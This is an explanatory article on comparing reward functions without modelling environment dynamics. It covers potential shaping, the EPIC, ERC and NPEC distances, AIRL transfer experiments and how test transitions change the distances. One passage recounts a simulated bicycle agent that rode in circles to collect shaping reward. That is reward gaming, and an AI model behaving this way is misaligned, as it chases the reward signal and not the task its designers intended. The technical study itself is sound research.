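# Distances between reward functions that ignore the environment's dynamics, and whether they predict transfer

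## Why a learned reward can work in one environment and fail in another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function determines the reward by assigning a number to each move the agent makes. This function is easy to write for a board game, but for most practical tasks nobody knows how to write it, so engineers fit one to data from people instead.

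A learned reward function can produce good behaviour in the environment where engineers fitted it and bad behaviour in a slightly different one, even though the user wants the same thing in both. Since 2020 several research groups have proposed distances that compare a learned reward function with a correct one without training an agent on either. The best known of these ignores how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

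### States, actions and dynamics

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a probability distribution over starting states, transition dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition dynamics T(s' | s, a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s'. The reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to that transition. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

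A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. An optimal policy has the highest expected return possible in the environment.

A delivery robot stands in a hall with doors to three rooms, A, B and C. Entering A gives a reward of 3, entering B gives 2 and entering C gives 0. Once inside a room, the robot stays there and gets no more reward. When every door is open, the optimal policy is to enter A, for a return of 3. If someone locks door A, the action "go to A" leaves the robot in the hall. This changes the transition dynamics but not the reward function, and the optimal policy is now to enter B, for a return of 2.

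Experiments on reward learning usually include a ground-truth reward, which the researchers treat as correct and hide from the learning algorithm. Regret is the ground-truth return of the best policy minus the ground-truth return of a policy trained on a different reward. If the robot goes to C while door A is locked, its regret is 2.

### How engineers learn a reward

In regression, people label individual moves with rewards and a model learns to predict the labels. In preference comparison, a person says which of two trajectories is better, and the engineer fits a reward function whose returns agree with the answers. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations, under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or close to it. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced adversarial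 IRL (AIRL), which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from those of a policy, trains the policy to fool the classifier, and extracts the reward function from the classifier.

A well-known weakness of IRL is that many reward functions explain the same demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. In the robot's hall, an expert who always walks straight to A gives no evidence about how B compares with C.

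### The retraining test

The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a new policy on it and see how that policy behaves, scoring it with the ground-truth reward if there is one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this retraining test the rollout method and notes its use in the earliest work on IRL. It takes a lot of computation, since every reward needs a full run of reinforcement learning, and the paper describes two kinds of error the test is prone to.

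Testing a learned reward by training a policy on it can give a false negative. The reward may match the user's wishes, but if the training algorithm fails to find a good policy for it, the engineer sees bad behaviour and may discard a good reward. Reinforcement learning fails often enough on hard tasks for this to be a practical worry, and the test result alone does not show whether the reward or the training was at fault.

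The false positive matters more for transfer. Gleave and colleagues illustrate it with three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the model has learned the order A, C, B. In the robot's hall, suppose the ground-truth rewards for rooms A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, and the learned rewards are 3, 0 and 2. With all doors open, a policy trained on either reward goes to A, so regret is zero and the learned reward passes the test. If door A is locked and the policy is retrained on the learned reward, the robot goes to C, the room the user likes least. Its regret is 2, the largest possible in the locked hall. Testing with all doors open could not have exposed the mistake, because no optimal policy in the open hall enters B or C.

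The fault can also lie in states that the agent sometimes wants to visit. Gleave and colleagues compare two hand-written rewards, Path and Cliff, on a grid of nine cells. If every move succeeds, the optimal policy for both runs along the middle row. If the agent may slip in the wrong direction, the optimal policy for Cliff moves to the top row, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid risking a fall with a penalty of 4. An engineer who retrained only on the grid without slipping could conclude that the two rewards are the same.

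One response is to retrain in a changed environment. Fu and colleagues did this with a simulated point navigating a small maze. They learned a reward with the wall in one place, then used it to train a new policy with the wall in another. This stricter test catches some false positives, but its result holds only for the environment the engineer chose. If somebody had tested the robot's faulty reward with door B locked instead of door A, the robot would have gone to A and the reward would have passed again.

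### Changes to a reward that never matter

Comparing the two reward functions directly would avoid both errors, but it requires knowing which differences between rewards are harmless. Positive scaling is a simple example of a harmless difference. Multiplying a reward function by λ > 0 multiplies the return of every trajectory by λ, so the ranking of policies stays the same under any dynamics.

The other harmless change came out of attempts to speed up learning. Engineers often add small rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice known as reward shaping, and it can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper of the same name, recalls an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding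 away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen illustrates the problem with a short line of states in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, one step forward and one step back together earn (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1, so without discounting an agent can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth. If each step back also loses 3, the round trip earns −2, the same as with no bonus.

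This repair is a case of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put on a general footing. Assign to every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

In Klassen's line the potential rises by 3 with each state closer to the goal. The added terms largely cancel along any trajectory. Over three steps their discounted sum is

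[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel, so after n steps the discounted shaping terms sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's return and does not change the ranking of policies. The argument does not depend on the transition dynamics, so the result holds for any dynamics.

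The guarantee can fail when an episode ends in a state with nonzero potential. Give room C a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9. Entering C now earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The robot then stays in C, where each further step adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and the discounted total of these losses is −4.5, which cancels the bonus. If the episode ended on entry instead, the robot would keep the 4.5 and prefer C to A. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the standard remedy for tasks that end, which is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

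Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a term F(s, a, s') added to the reward does not have the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), then there exist some transition dynamics and some reward function R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R. Potential shaping is therefore the only kind of addition that is safe when both the dynamics and the original reward are unknown. Other additions may still do no damage in a particular environment, or even in most environments. The robot's faulty reward, for example, differs from the ground truth by −2 on entering B and +2 on entering C, which no potential can produce, but the error does no damage until somebody locks door A.

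Potential shaping can remain the only safe addition to a reward even when the dynamics are partly known. In a grid world, for example, an engineer usually knows that the agent can move only to neighbouring cells, and may be unsure only about where the walls are or whether moves can slip. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved that such knowledge makes no other additions safe, under a mild condition: whenever two different next states are possible from some state, there must be two different actions, one of which could lead to the first and the other to the second. Fixing a single set of dynamics does make other additions safe, such as S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states while keeping its average for each state and action.

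### How the old dynamics get into a learned reward

Since potential shaping is harmless under all dynamics, it is odd at first sight that Fu and colleagues blame shaping for the failure of IRL rewards when the dynamics change. The explanation lies in what the reward function takes as input. The harmless term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the state in which the agent actually lands. Many learned reward functions take only the current state and the action. In a deterministic environment, where each action has one certain outcome T(s, a), such a function can reproduce the effect of shaping by absorbing that outcome:

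r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s).

In the environment where the engineer learned the reward, T(s, a) is the next state, so the formula is ordinary potential shaping. After the dynamics change, the same action leads to a different state, but the reward is still calculated from the old one. A cruder version of this failure would occur in the robot's hall if an electrician swapped the wires so that the button for A opened door C. A reward of 3 for pressing the button, rather than for entering room A, would then lead the robot to C.

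Fu and colleagues word their claim too broadly. It also covers shaped rewards that take s' as an input, and for those the telescoping sum holds under any dynamics. The claim is correct for rewards that depend only on state and action, and their experiments support it. They generated random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, in which the ground-truth reward is 1 for any action taken in one particular state. AIRL recovered the ground truth when restricted to rewards that depend only on the state. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned something close to the advantage function, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. The advantage depends on the dynamics because it reflects everything that follows an action. After the researchers replaced the transition probabilities, a policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while one trained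 on the state-action reward did only slightly better than random choice.

The maze results were similar. After Fu and colleagues moved the wall, only agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged agents to follow the old route, which the wall now blocked. In another task, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant running forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its front legs. With the state-only reward, a newly trained ant turned to face its direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs. The other methods produced no forward movement.

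However, state-only rewards are a limited remedy. Fu and colleagues prove that such a reward transfers to all dynamics, but they assume that the true reward also depends only on the state and that the states of the training environment are connected in a certain way. If a user cares about the energy the robot uses for each action, the true reward depends on the action as well, and no state-only reward can represent it.

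### What a distance between rewards has to ignore

Gleave and colleagues combine scaling and shaping in one definition. Two reward functions R_A and R_B are equivalent if there is a number λ > 0 and a bounded potential Φ such that, for every state, action and next state,

R_B(s, a, s') = λR_A(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for every choice of transition dynamics and starting states. Adding a constant c to every reward gives an equivalent reward, because it has the same effect as a potential equal to c/(γ − 1) in all states. The robot's learned reward and its ground truth are not equivalent. Both give zero reward for staying put, so any potential that relates them must be zero in all four states, and no single multiplier turns the scores 3, 2, 0 into 3, 0, 2.

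Ordinary measures of the difference between rewards can misjudge whether two rewards rank policies the same way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show this in *STARC* for the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two rewards. A reward R and its multiple cR, with c positive, rank all policies identically, yet the L2 distance between them grows without limit as c grows. If ε is a tiny positive number, εR and −εR are almost identical by this measure but rank policies in opposite order. They also object to measuring a learned reward's accuracy on a held-out test set, because high accuracy there covers the kind of data in the test set, and a policy that optimises the reward will move away from that kind of data.

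A pseudometric is the right tool for comparing reward functions. It is a function d that assigns a number, zero or greater, to each pair of objects, with d(x, x) = 0, d(x, y) = d(y, x) and the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). A metric must also satisfy d(x, y) = 0 only if x and y are the same object. This extra condition is a defect for reward functions, because any metric would put some distance between R and 2R, which are different functions but have the same optimal policies in every environment. A pseudometric can set the distance to zero for all equivalent rewards, and Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC, their dynamics-free distance, to do so.

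The triangle inequality is useful when the ground-truth reward is hard to query, for example because each answer takes a person's time. Gleave and colleagues suggest doing the queries once, to build a proxy reward whose distance from the ground truth is at most ε. Anyone can then compare a new learned reward with the proxy, and the learned reward's distance from the ground truth is at most the measured distance plus ε.

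## How EPIC removes shaping and measures distance

EPIC first replaces each reward function with a standard version without potential shaping, then measures how strongly the two standard versions correlate over a set of transitions. Positive scaling doesn't change this correlation, so two rewards that differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling have distance zero. Neither step requires knowing the transition dynamics, although the transitions used for the comparison may come from a particular environment.

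### The canonically shaped reward

Gleave and colleagues call the standard version the canonically shaped reward. To compute it, choose a probability distribution D_S over states and another, D_A, over actions. Draw two states S and S' independently from D_S, and an action A from D_A. The canonically shaped reward of R is then

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

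Lowercase letters are the transition being scored, capital letters are random draws, and E is the average over those draws. Each of the three averages removes a different part of the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

| Term | What it measures | What it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| −E[R(s, A, S')] | the average reward for leaving s | −Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s', A, S')] | the average reward for leaving s', discounted | γΦ(s') |
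| −γE[R(S, A, S')] | the average reward over all random transitions, discounted | the constant that the other two leave behind |

Shaping with a potential Φ lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s). The average reward for leaving s falls by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. Shaping also raises every reward for arriving in s' by γΦ(s'). Since the average reward for leaving s' has fallen by Φ(s'), adding γ times that average cancels the increase.

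The canonically shaped reward is a shaped version of R whose potential is the average reward for leaving a state, plus a constant. Canonicalising R therefore doesn't change which policies are optimal.

The next state S' in these averages is drawn independently from D_S, not from the environment's dynamics, so in a maze the formula includes the reward for jumping from one corner to the opposite one. Gleave and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a transition that is impossible where the reward was learned may be possible where it is used. Later work criticizes this choice, since a learned reward may give meaningless values to jumps that were absent from its training data.

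### Why the shaping disappears

The proof takes a few lines. C is linear in the reward, because it only adds and averages reward values. If R' = R + F, with F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), then C(R') = C(R) + C(F), and it is enough to show that C(F) = 0. Write m for the average potential E[Φ(S)]. S' has the same distribution as S, so E[Φ(S')] is also m. The four parts of C(F) are

- F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
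- γE[F(s', A, S')] = γ²m − γΦ(s')
- −E[F(s, A, S')] = −γm + Φ(s)
- −γE[F(S, A, S')] = −γ²m + γm

and they add up to zero. The only assumption is that S and S' have the same distribution. The result holds for every choice of D_S and D_A, and the transition dynamics appear nowhere.

The proof requires the shaping term to contain the state the agent actually reaches. In state-action rewards with the old dynamics built in, the term is γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s) instead. The formula still contributes −γΦ(s'), but this cancels γΦ(T(s, a)) only on transitions where the action has its old effect. Where the action now leads elsewhere, a difference remains and correctly adds to the distance.

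The choice of D_S and D_A still affects the distance between rewards that are not equivalent. Gleave and colleagues show that an error of size λ in a learned reward on a single transition, from x by action u to x', changes the shaping applied by the formula by at most λ(1 + γD_S(x))D_A(u)D_S(x'). With three states, three actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 0.14λ. If D_S and D_A put all their weight on that transition, it can reach 1.9λ. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad distributions, so that one odd value cannot distort the standard version of the whole reward.

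### From canonical rewards to a distance

The second step needs a coverage distribution D, which fixes the transitions for the comparison and the weight of each. Draw a transition (S, A, S') from D, let X be its score under C(R_A) and Y its score under C(R_B), and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between X and Y. The EPIC distance is

D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the two canonical rewards are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1) and 1 when they are perfectly anticorrelated (ρ = −1). Uncorrelated rewards (ρ = 0) have a distance of about 0.71, not 0.5.

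Pearson correlation ignores scale and shift because it works on standardised values. To standardise X, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. Doubling every reward doubles both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation, and adding 5 to every reward moves the mean by 5, so the standardised values stay the same in both cases. The correlation is the average product of the standardised values Z(X) and Z(Y). Expanding the square gives

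E[(Z(X) − Z(Y))²] = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 4 · (1 − ρ)/2,

so the Pearson distance is half the root-mean-square gap between the standardised values.

The square root makes EPIC satisfy the triangle inequality, as root-mean-square differences do. This means the distance from X to W is never more than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to W. The simpler quantity 1 − ρ can violate this. If X and Y have correlation 0.71, Y and W have correlation 0.71, and X and W have correlation 0, then 1 − ρ gives 0.29 for each of the first two pairs, which sum to 0.58, but 1 for X and W. EPIC gives 0.38 for each of the first two pairs, which sum to 0.76, and 0.71 for X and W.

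Geometrically, a reward function on a finite environment is a vector with one entry for each transition. Skalse and colleagues prove that ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two canonical rewards, after weighting each transition by its probability, so the EPIC distance is the sine of half that angle. The proof requires the canonical rewards to have mean zero, which holds when the coverage distribution draws S, A and S' independently from D_S, D_A and D_S, the distributions used for canonicalising. Gleave and colleagues also allow other coverage distributions, such as transitions recorded from an agent in the environment. Invariance and the triangle inequality still hold for these distributions, but Skalse and colleagues point out that some of the original paper's other results do not.

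### A worked example

In the earlier example, the user prefers state A to B and B to C. The agent can move from any state to any state, including the one it is in, and receives its reward on arrival. The true rewards for arriving in A, B and C are (2, 1, 0). The learned rewards are (2, 0, 1), which reverses the order of B and C. All nine transitions have equal weight.

Since the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, the average reward for leaving any state is 1. The formula gives r(s') + γ − 1 − γ, which is r(s') − 1. Canonicalising therefore subtracts the mean, leaving (1, 0, −1) for the true reward and (1, −1, 0) for the learned one. The average product of the two is 1/3 and each has variance 2/3, so ρ = 0.5. The EPIC distance is √(0.5/2) = 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two canonicalised rewards.

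Now shape the true reward with the potential Φ = (3, 0, 0) and γ = 0.9. Arriving in A earns an extra 2.7 and leaving A costs 3, which gives these rewards:

| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 1.7 | −2 | −3 |
| from B | 4.7 | 1 | 0 |
| from C | 4.7 | 1 | 0 |

The shaped table looks very different from (2, 1, 0). Without canonicalising, its Pearson distance from the unshaped reward is about 0.33, even though the two are equivalent. With Φ = (−3, 0, 0) the distance rises to about 0.77, so the true reward after harmless shaping is further from the original than the learned reward is, even though the learned reward contains a real mistake.

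The canonical formula repairs this. The average reward for leaving A is now −1.1, for leaving B or C it is 1.9, and the overall average is 0.9. For the move from B to A the formula gives

4.7 + 0.9 × (−1.1) − 1.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 1,

and for the move from A to A it gives 1.7 − 0.99 + 1.1 − 0.81 = 1. Both equal the canonical value for arriving in A under the unshaped reward. The other seven entries match in the same way, so the EPIC distance between the shaped and unshaped rewards is 0, and the distance from either to the learned reward is 0.5.

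### Shaping as a gradient

Potential shaping has a close parallel in physics. The work gravity does on a hiker depends only on the heights at the start and end of the walk, because the force is the gradient of a potential. Jenner and colleagues formalize this parallel by treating an environment as a graph, with states as points and possible transitions as arrows. They define the gradient of a potential Φ as the shaping term, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and replace the line integral, which adds up the force along a path, with the return of a trajectory. They call a reward conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same starting state have the same return, and prove that the conservative rewards are exactly the shaping terms with a bounded potential.

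We can therefore test for shaping by comparing two different two-step paths with the same start and end, which Jenner and colleagues call a diamond. Pure shaping must give both paths the same return, γ²Φ(end) − Φ(start). In the example, the learned reward minus the true one is (0, −1, 1). Under this difference, going from A to B and back earns −1, while going from A to C and back earns +1, so no potential can account for it. Multiplying the true reward by any λ > 0 before subtracting doesn't help, because the two returns still differ by 1 + λ. Jenner and colleagues prove that when any two moves from the same state can be completed to a diamond, as they can here, a reward that gives both paths of every diamond the same return is pure shaping.

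Jenner and colleagues describe another way to canonicalise within the same framework. Every reward splits in exactly one way into a shaping term and a remainder that is at right angles to all shaping terms. They propose the remainder as the representative of all rewards that differ from it only by shaping. It has zero divergence, meaning that for each state the rewards of the outgoing transitions balance the discounted rewards of the incoming ones. It also has the smallest weighted L2 norm of any reward that shaping can produce from the original.

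EPIC's representative is q(s'), where q = (1, 0, −1) is the true reward minus its mean. The divergence-free representative is about 0.55q(s') + 0.50q(s), which spreads the reward between arriving in a state and leaving it. The distance between the true and learned rewards is 0.5 with either version, but in larger environments the two distances can differ. The divergence-free version is more stable, since a small change to a reward never moves it by more than the size of the change, while EPIC's formula can enlarge a change, in this example by about a third. The divergence-free version also uses only the transitions in the graph, so it avoids impossible jumps. But computing it requires knowing the graph and solving a system of equations with one unknown for each state, whereas EPIC needs only averages, which are easy to estimate by sampling.

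### Estimating the distance by sampling

In a small grid a computer can calculate EPIC exactly. For robots with continuous positions and speeds, Gleave and colleagues estimate it as follows.

1. Draw a batch of N_V transitions (s, a, s') from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw a batch of N_M pairs (x, u), with state x from D_S and action u from D_A.
3. For each transition in the first batch, compute R(s, a, s') plus γ times the mean of R(s', u, x), minus the mean of R(s, u, x), with both means taken over the second batch.
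4. Do the same for the other reward function, and compute the Pearson distance between the two lists of N_V numbers.

The constant −γE[R(S, A, S')] drops out, because Pearson correlation ignores shifts. The number of reward evaluations grows as N_V × N_M.

When the same pairs (x, u) are used for s and for s', shaping changes the two means by γ²m̂ − γΦ(s') and −γm̂ + Φ(s), where m̂ is the average potential in the batch. These changes exactly cancel the potentials of s and s' in the shaped reward, leaving only a constant. Equivalent rewards therefore get distance zero, up to rounding, even from a tiny batch, and sampling error affects only the distances between rewards that are not equivalent.

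Gleave and colleagues timed EPIC on PointMass, a simple simulation in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the middle. They made 25 comparisons among five reward functions on a single desktop processor. The quick version of EPIC used N_V = N_M = 4,096, and the full version used 32,768 for both. The table also includes two simpler distances, ERC and NPEC, described below, and the estimated time to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

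| Method | Time | Steps in the environment | Reward evaluations | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, quick | 17 seconds | 8,192 | 17 million | 0.023 |
| EPIC, full | 1.9 hours | 65,536 | 1.07 billion | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 6.6 million | 6.6 million | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8.3 hours | 75 million | 75 million | 0.316 |
| Training policies | 4.1 hours | 75 million | 75 million | not given |

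Most people would want the quick version, since the full version took about 400 times as long and narrowed the widest interval only fourfold. EPIC's largest saving is in environment steps, which use the most resources when the environment is a real robot or a slow simulator. In exchange, it needs many more reward evaluations. These take little compute for the small reward functions in this test, but would take far more for a large neural network that has to process an image each time.

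*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies EPIC to vision-language models, which can act as reward functions by judging from images how well an agent is doing. Fine-tuning lowered the EPIC distance to the ground-truth reward in every environment, and the paper concludes that the reward had improved, not just shaping that made training easier. This conclusion depends on EPIC removing shaping before it compares rewards. With a plain correlation, a change in shaping alone could have produced the same drop.

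### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues found no established method to compare EPIC with, so they built two alternatives. Both are natural first ideas, and the reasons they fail explain much of EPIC's design.

Episode return correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the returns that two reward functions give to the same set of trajectories. Earlier researchers had drawn scatter plots of learned returns against true returns, and ERC summarises such a plot as a single number. It is easy to compute, and it compares the returns that agents are supposed to maximise. If every episode starts in the same state and is long enough, shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every return, which does not change the correlation.

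Shaping can change the ERC distance when the starting state is random. Suppose episodes start in X or Y with equal chance, and two rewards give unrelated returns with a standard deviation of 1. The ERC distance is 0.71, the correct value for unrelated returns. If both rewards are then shaped with a potential of 10 at X and 0 everywhere else, every return from X drops by 10 under both rewards. The starting state now accounts for nearly all the variation in returns, so the correlation rises to 0.96 and the distance falls to 0.14, although the rewards are as unrelated as before. If the potential at X is instead 10 for one reward and −10 for the other, the distance rises to 0.99. Gleave and colleagues show that the right choice of potentials can move the ERC distance between any two rewards towards 0 or 1.

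Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) compares R_A with R_B by searching all rewards equivalent to R_A, over every positive scale and every potential, for the one closest to R_B. It measures closeness by the L^p distance, which is the average of |difference|^p over the coverage distribution, raised to the power 1/p. The result depends on the scale of R_B, so NPEC divides it by the distance from R_B to the nearest reward equivalent to zero. Searching both classes at once would not work, because scaling both rewards towards zero brings any two classes arbitrarily close together.

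NPEC is not symmetric, so it is not a pseudometric. The paper's counterexample has two states, one action, no discounting, and a coverage distribution that contains only transitions from a state to itself, where shaping has no effect. R_A is 0 in one state and 2 in the other, and R_B is 1 in both. With p = 1, the rescaling of R_A closest to R_B is (0, 1), at an average distance of 0.5. No rescaling (λ, λ) of R_B has an average distance to R_A of less than 1. The divisor is 1 in both directions, so the distance from R_A to R_B is 0.5 and the distance from R_B to R_A is 1. The triangle-inequality argument for replacing the ground truth with a proxy that is easier to evaluate requires a symmetric distance.

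In practice, the search causes more trouble than the asymmetry. Outside small grids, Gleave and colleagues have to run it by gradient descent, fitting a neural network as the potential along with a scale and a shift. They found that the descent converges reliably only if the scale and shift start close to their best values, which they calculate beforehand by least squares. An unfinished search makes both the distance and its divisor too large, so their ratio can be wrong in either direction. The true ratio never exceeds 1, but the estimates often did on HalfCheetah and Hopper, two standard simulations of running robots, and their confidence intervals were often wider than 0.2. The search is also slow. The paper's main text gives 31 hours for the PointMass comparisons, while its timing table gives 8.3 hours for the same comparisons.

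### Tests on hand-designed rewards

Hand-written rewards make good test cases because the right answer is known in advance. Gleave and colleagues calculated the distances exactly on a grid of nine cells. Their reward Sparse gives reward only at the goal, while Dense gives it at many steps along the way. The two look different when plotted, but Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, so the EPIC distance between them is 0.

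The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, although retraining can reveal a difference between these two rewards only if the agent may slip. EPIC gives equal weight to every action in every cell, so moves into the cliff count as much as moves along the middle row, and the penalty of 4 for entering the cliff contributes to the distance. On a slippery floor, the agent would make those same moves by accident. EPIC therefore detects the difference without a simulation of a slippery grid, but only because the coverage distribution includes moves into the cliff.

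NPEC gave similar results on the same grid but separated the rewards less well. The distances from a reward named Penalty to all the others were between 0.98 and 1.0 under NPEC, and between 0.66 and 1.0 under EPIC.

In PointMass, the sparse reward is 1 when the agent is within 0.05 of the middle, and the dense reward adds shaping that depends on the distance from the middle. The sparse and dense rewards are equivalent when both include a penalty on hard acceleration or both omit it, which gives two equivalent pairs. The estimated EPIC distance was below 0.001 for both pairs. For one of them, NPEC gave a distance of 0.58 because its search did not find the minimum, and ERC gave 0.56 because PointMass starts each episode at a random position. An engineer relying on ERC would conclude that these two equivalent rewards are close to unrelated.

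ERC did better than EPIC in one case, the Hopper rewards for running or backflipping, either forwards or backwards. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 to every pair of a running reward and a backflip reward, even when both were for the same direction. ERC gave lower distances to those same-direction pairs, which is closer to how a person would describe the behaviours. Gleave and colleagues call ERC attractive in some circumstances but warn against using it alone, because shaping can make its distances misleading.

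Two rewards at distance zero can also differ in how easily an agent learns from them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which benchmarks methods where a language model writes reward code and revises it after seeing the trained agent, notes that a reward for completing a robot task can be well aligned and still too sparse for an agent to learn from without help. Shaping is a common form of help, and EPIC removes it by design. Sparse and Dense have the same optimal policies, but a real training run may succeed on one and fail on the other.

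## How the choice of test transitions changes the distance

EPIC's formula contains no transition dynamics, but the distance still depends on the chosen state, action and coverage distributions. When two rewards are not equivalent, these distributions determine how much each error counts.

The test transitions can also make the distance depend on the environment's dynamics. Outside small grids, engineers usually collect these transitions by recording a policy in some environment, so the sample depends on both the policy and that environment's dynamics.

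### One pair of rewards, many distances

In the A, B, C example, with true rewards (2, 1, 0) and learned rewards (2, 0, 1), the EPIC distance was 0.5 when all nine transitions had equal weight. If the recordings never include C, the canonical rewards for A and B are (0.5, −0.5) for the true reward and (1, −1) for the learned one. These correlate perfectly, so the distance is 0. But if somebody later blocks A, an agent trained on the learned reward still goes to C. Gleave and colleagues note that, in general, a state absent from both the state distribution and the coverage distribution has no effect on the distance.

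Leaving out A has the opposite effect. The true rewards for B and C are (1, 0) and the learned ones are (0, 1), so the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1. The distance between the same two reward functions can therefore be 0, 0.5 or 1.

A rare state affects the distance little more than an absent one. If A and B equally share the weight not given to C, the distance depends on C's weight as follows.

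| Share of transitions that arrive in C | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| one third | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.15 |
| none | 0 |

The harm from confusing B with C once A is blocked is the same in every row.

### Random, expert and mixed recordings

Gleave and colleagues measured this sensitivity in PointMaze, the maze that Fu and colleagues used for their transfer experiment. They recorded three policies in the original maze: a random policy, which visits many states; an expert, whose recordings concentrate around the goal; and a mixture that switches between random and expert actions with probability 0.05 at each step. They took the state and action distributions for canonicalising from the same recordings.

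They then compared four learned rewards with the ground truth. The table gives the distances multiplied by 1,000.

| Learned reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixed | NPEC, random | NPEC, expert | NPEC, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | 1.42 | 38.9 | 0.35 |
| Preference comparison | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | 8.51 | 1,333 | 9.74 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | 817 | 2,706 | 488 |
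| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | 1,067 | 2,040 | 1,039 |

No EPIC distance changes by as much as a factor of 2 between recordings, and the order of the four rewards never changes. NPEC, which searches for the nearest equivalent reward, varies much more. Its distance from the ground truth to the state-only AIRL reward is 96 times its distance to the preference reward under random recordings, but only twice as large under expert recordings. This ratio falls from 22 to about 1.5 for ERC, which correlates episode returns, and from about 8 to 5 for EPIC.

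Some of NPEC's variation across test transitions is estimation error. For the state-action AIRL reward under expert recordings, NPEC's 95% confidence interval runs from 723 to 4,378, although the true value cannot exceed 1,000. EPIC's estimates for the four learned rewards are accurate to within 1%.

EPIC is probably steady here partly because of the rewards under test. If a learned reward is wrong in many places, almost any sample of transitions will include some of the errors, but a sample will miss an error confined to one region, like the one at C, unless it includes transitions from that region.

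### Mirage, a reward built to fool the distances

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward of this kind, called Mirage. It equals the ground truth everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the true goal. The mirage state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall. A random policy rarely reaches it, and an expert is even less likely to, because the state is not near the best route to the goal.

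The EPIC distance from Mirage to the ground truth, multiplied by 1,000, is 17.0 under random recordings, 0.05 under expert recordings and 397 under mixed recordings. The expert figure equals the estimated distance from the ground truth to itself. A policy trained on Mirage has a ground-truth return of about −30, compared with about −5 for a policy trained on the ground truth. An engineer who used random or expert recordings to choose among Mirage and the four learned rewards would have picked Mirage, which produced one of the two worst policies in the original maze. Mirage's ERC and NPEC distances were also small under both random and expert recordings.

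The estimate under random recordings is unreliable, with a confidence interval from 3.5 to 35, probably because it depends on how many of the sampled runs happen to come near the mirage.

Mixed recordings expose Mirage because the expert's actions often take the agent round the wall, and the random actions then take it away from the goal. This worked for one particular false reward, but mixed recordings would still miss one in a corner that neither policy approaches.

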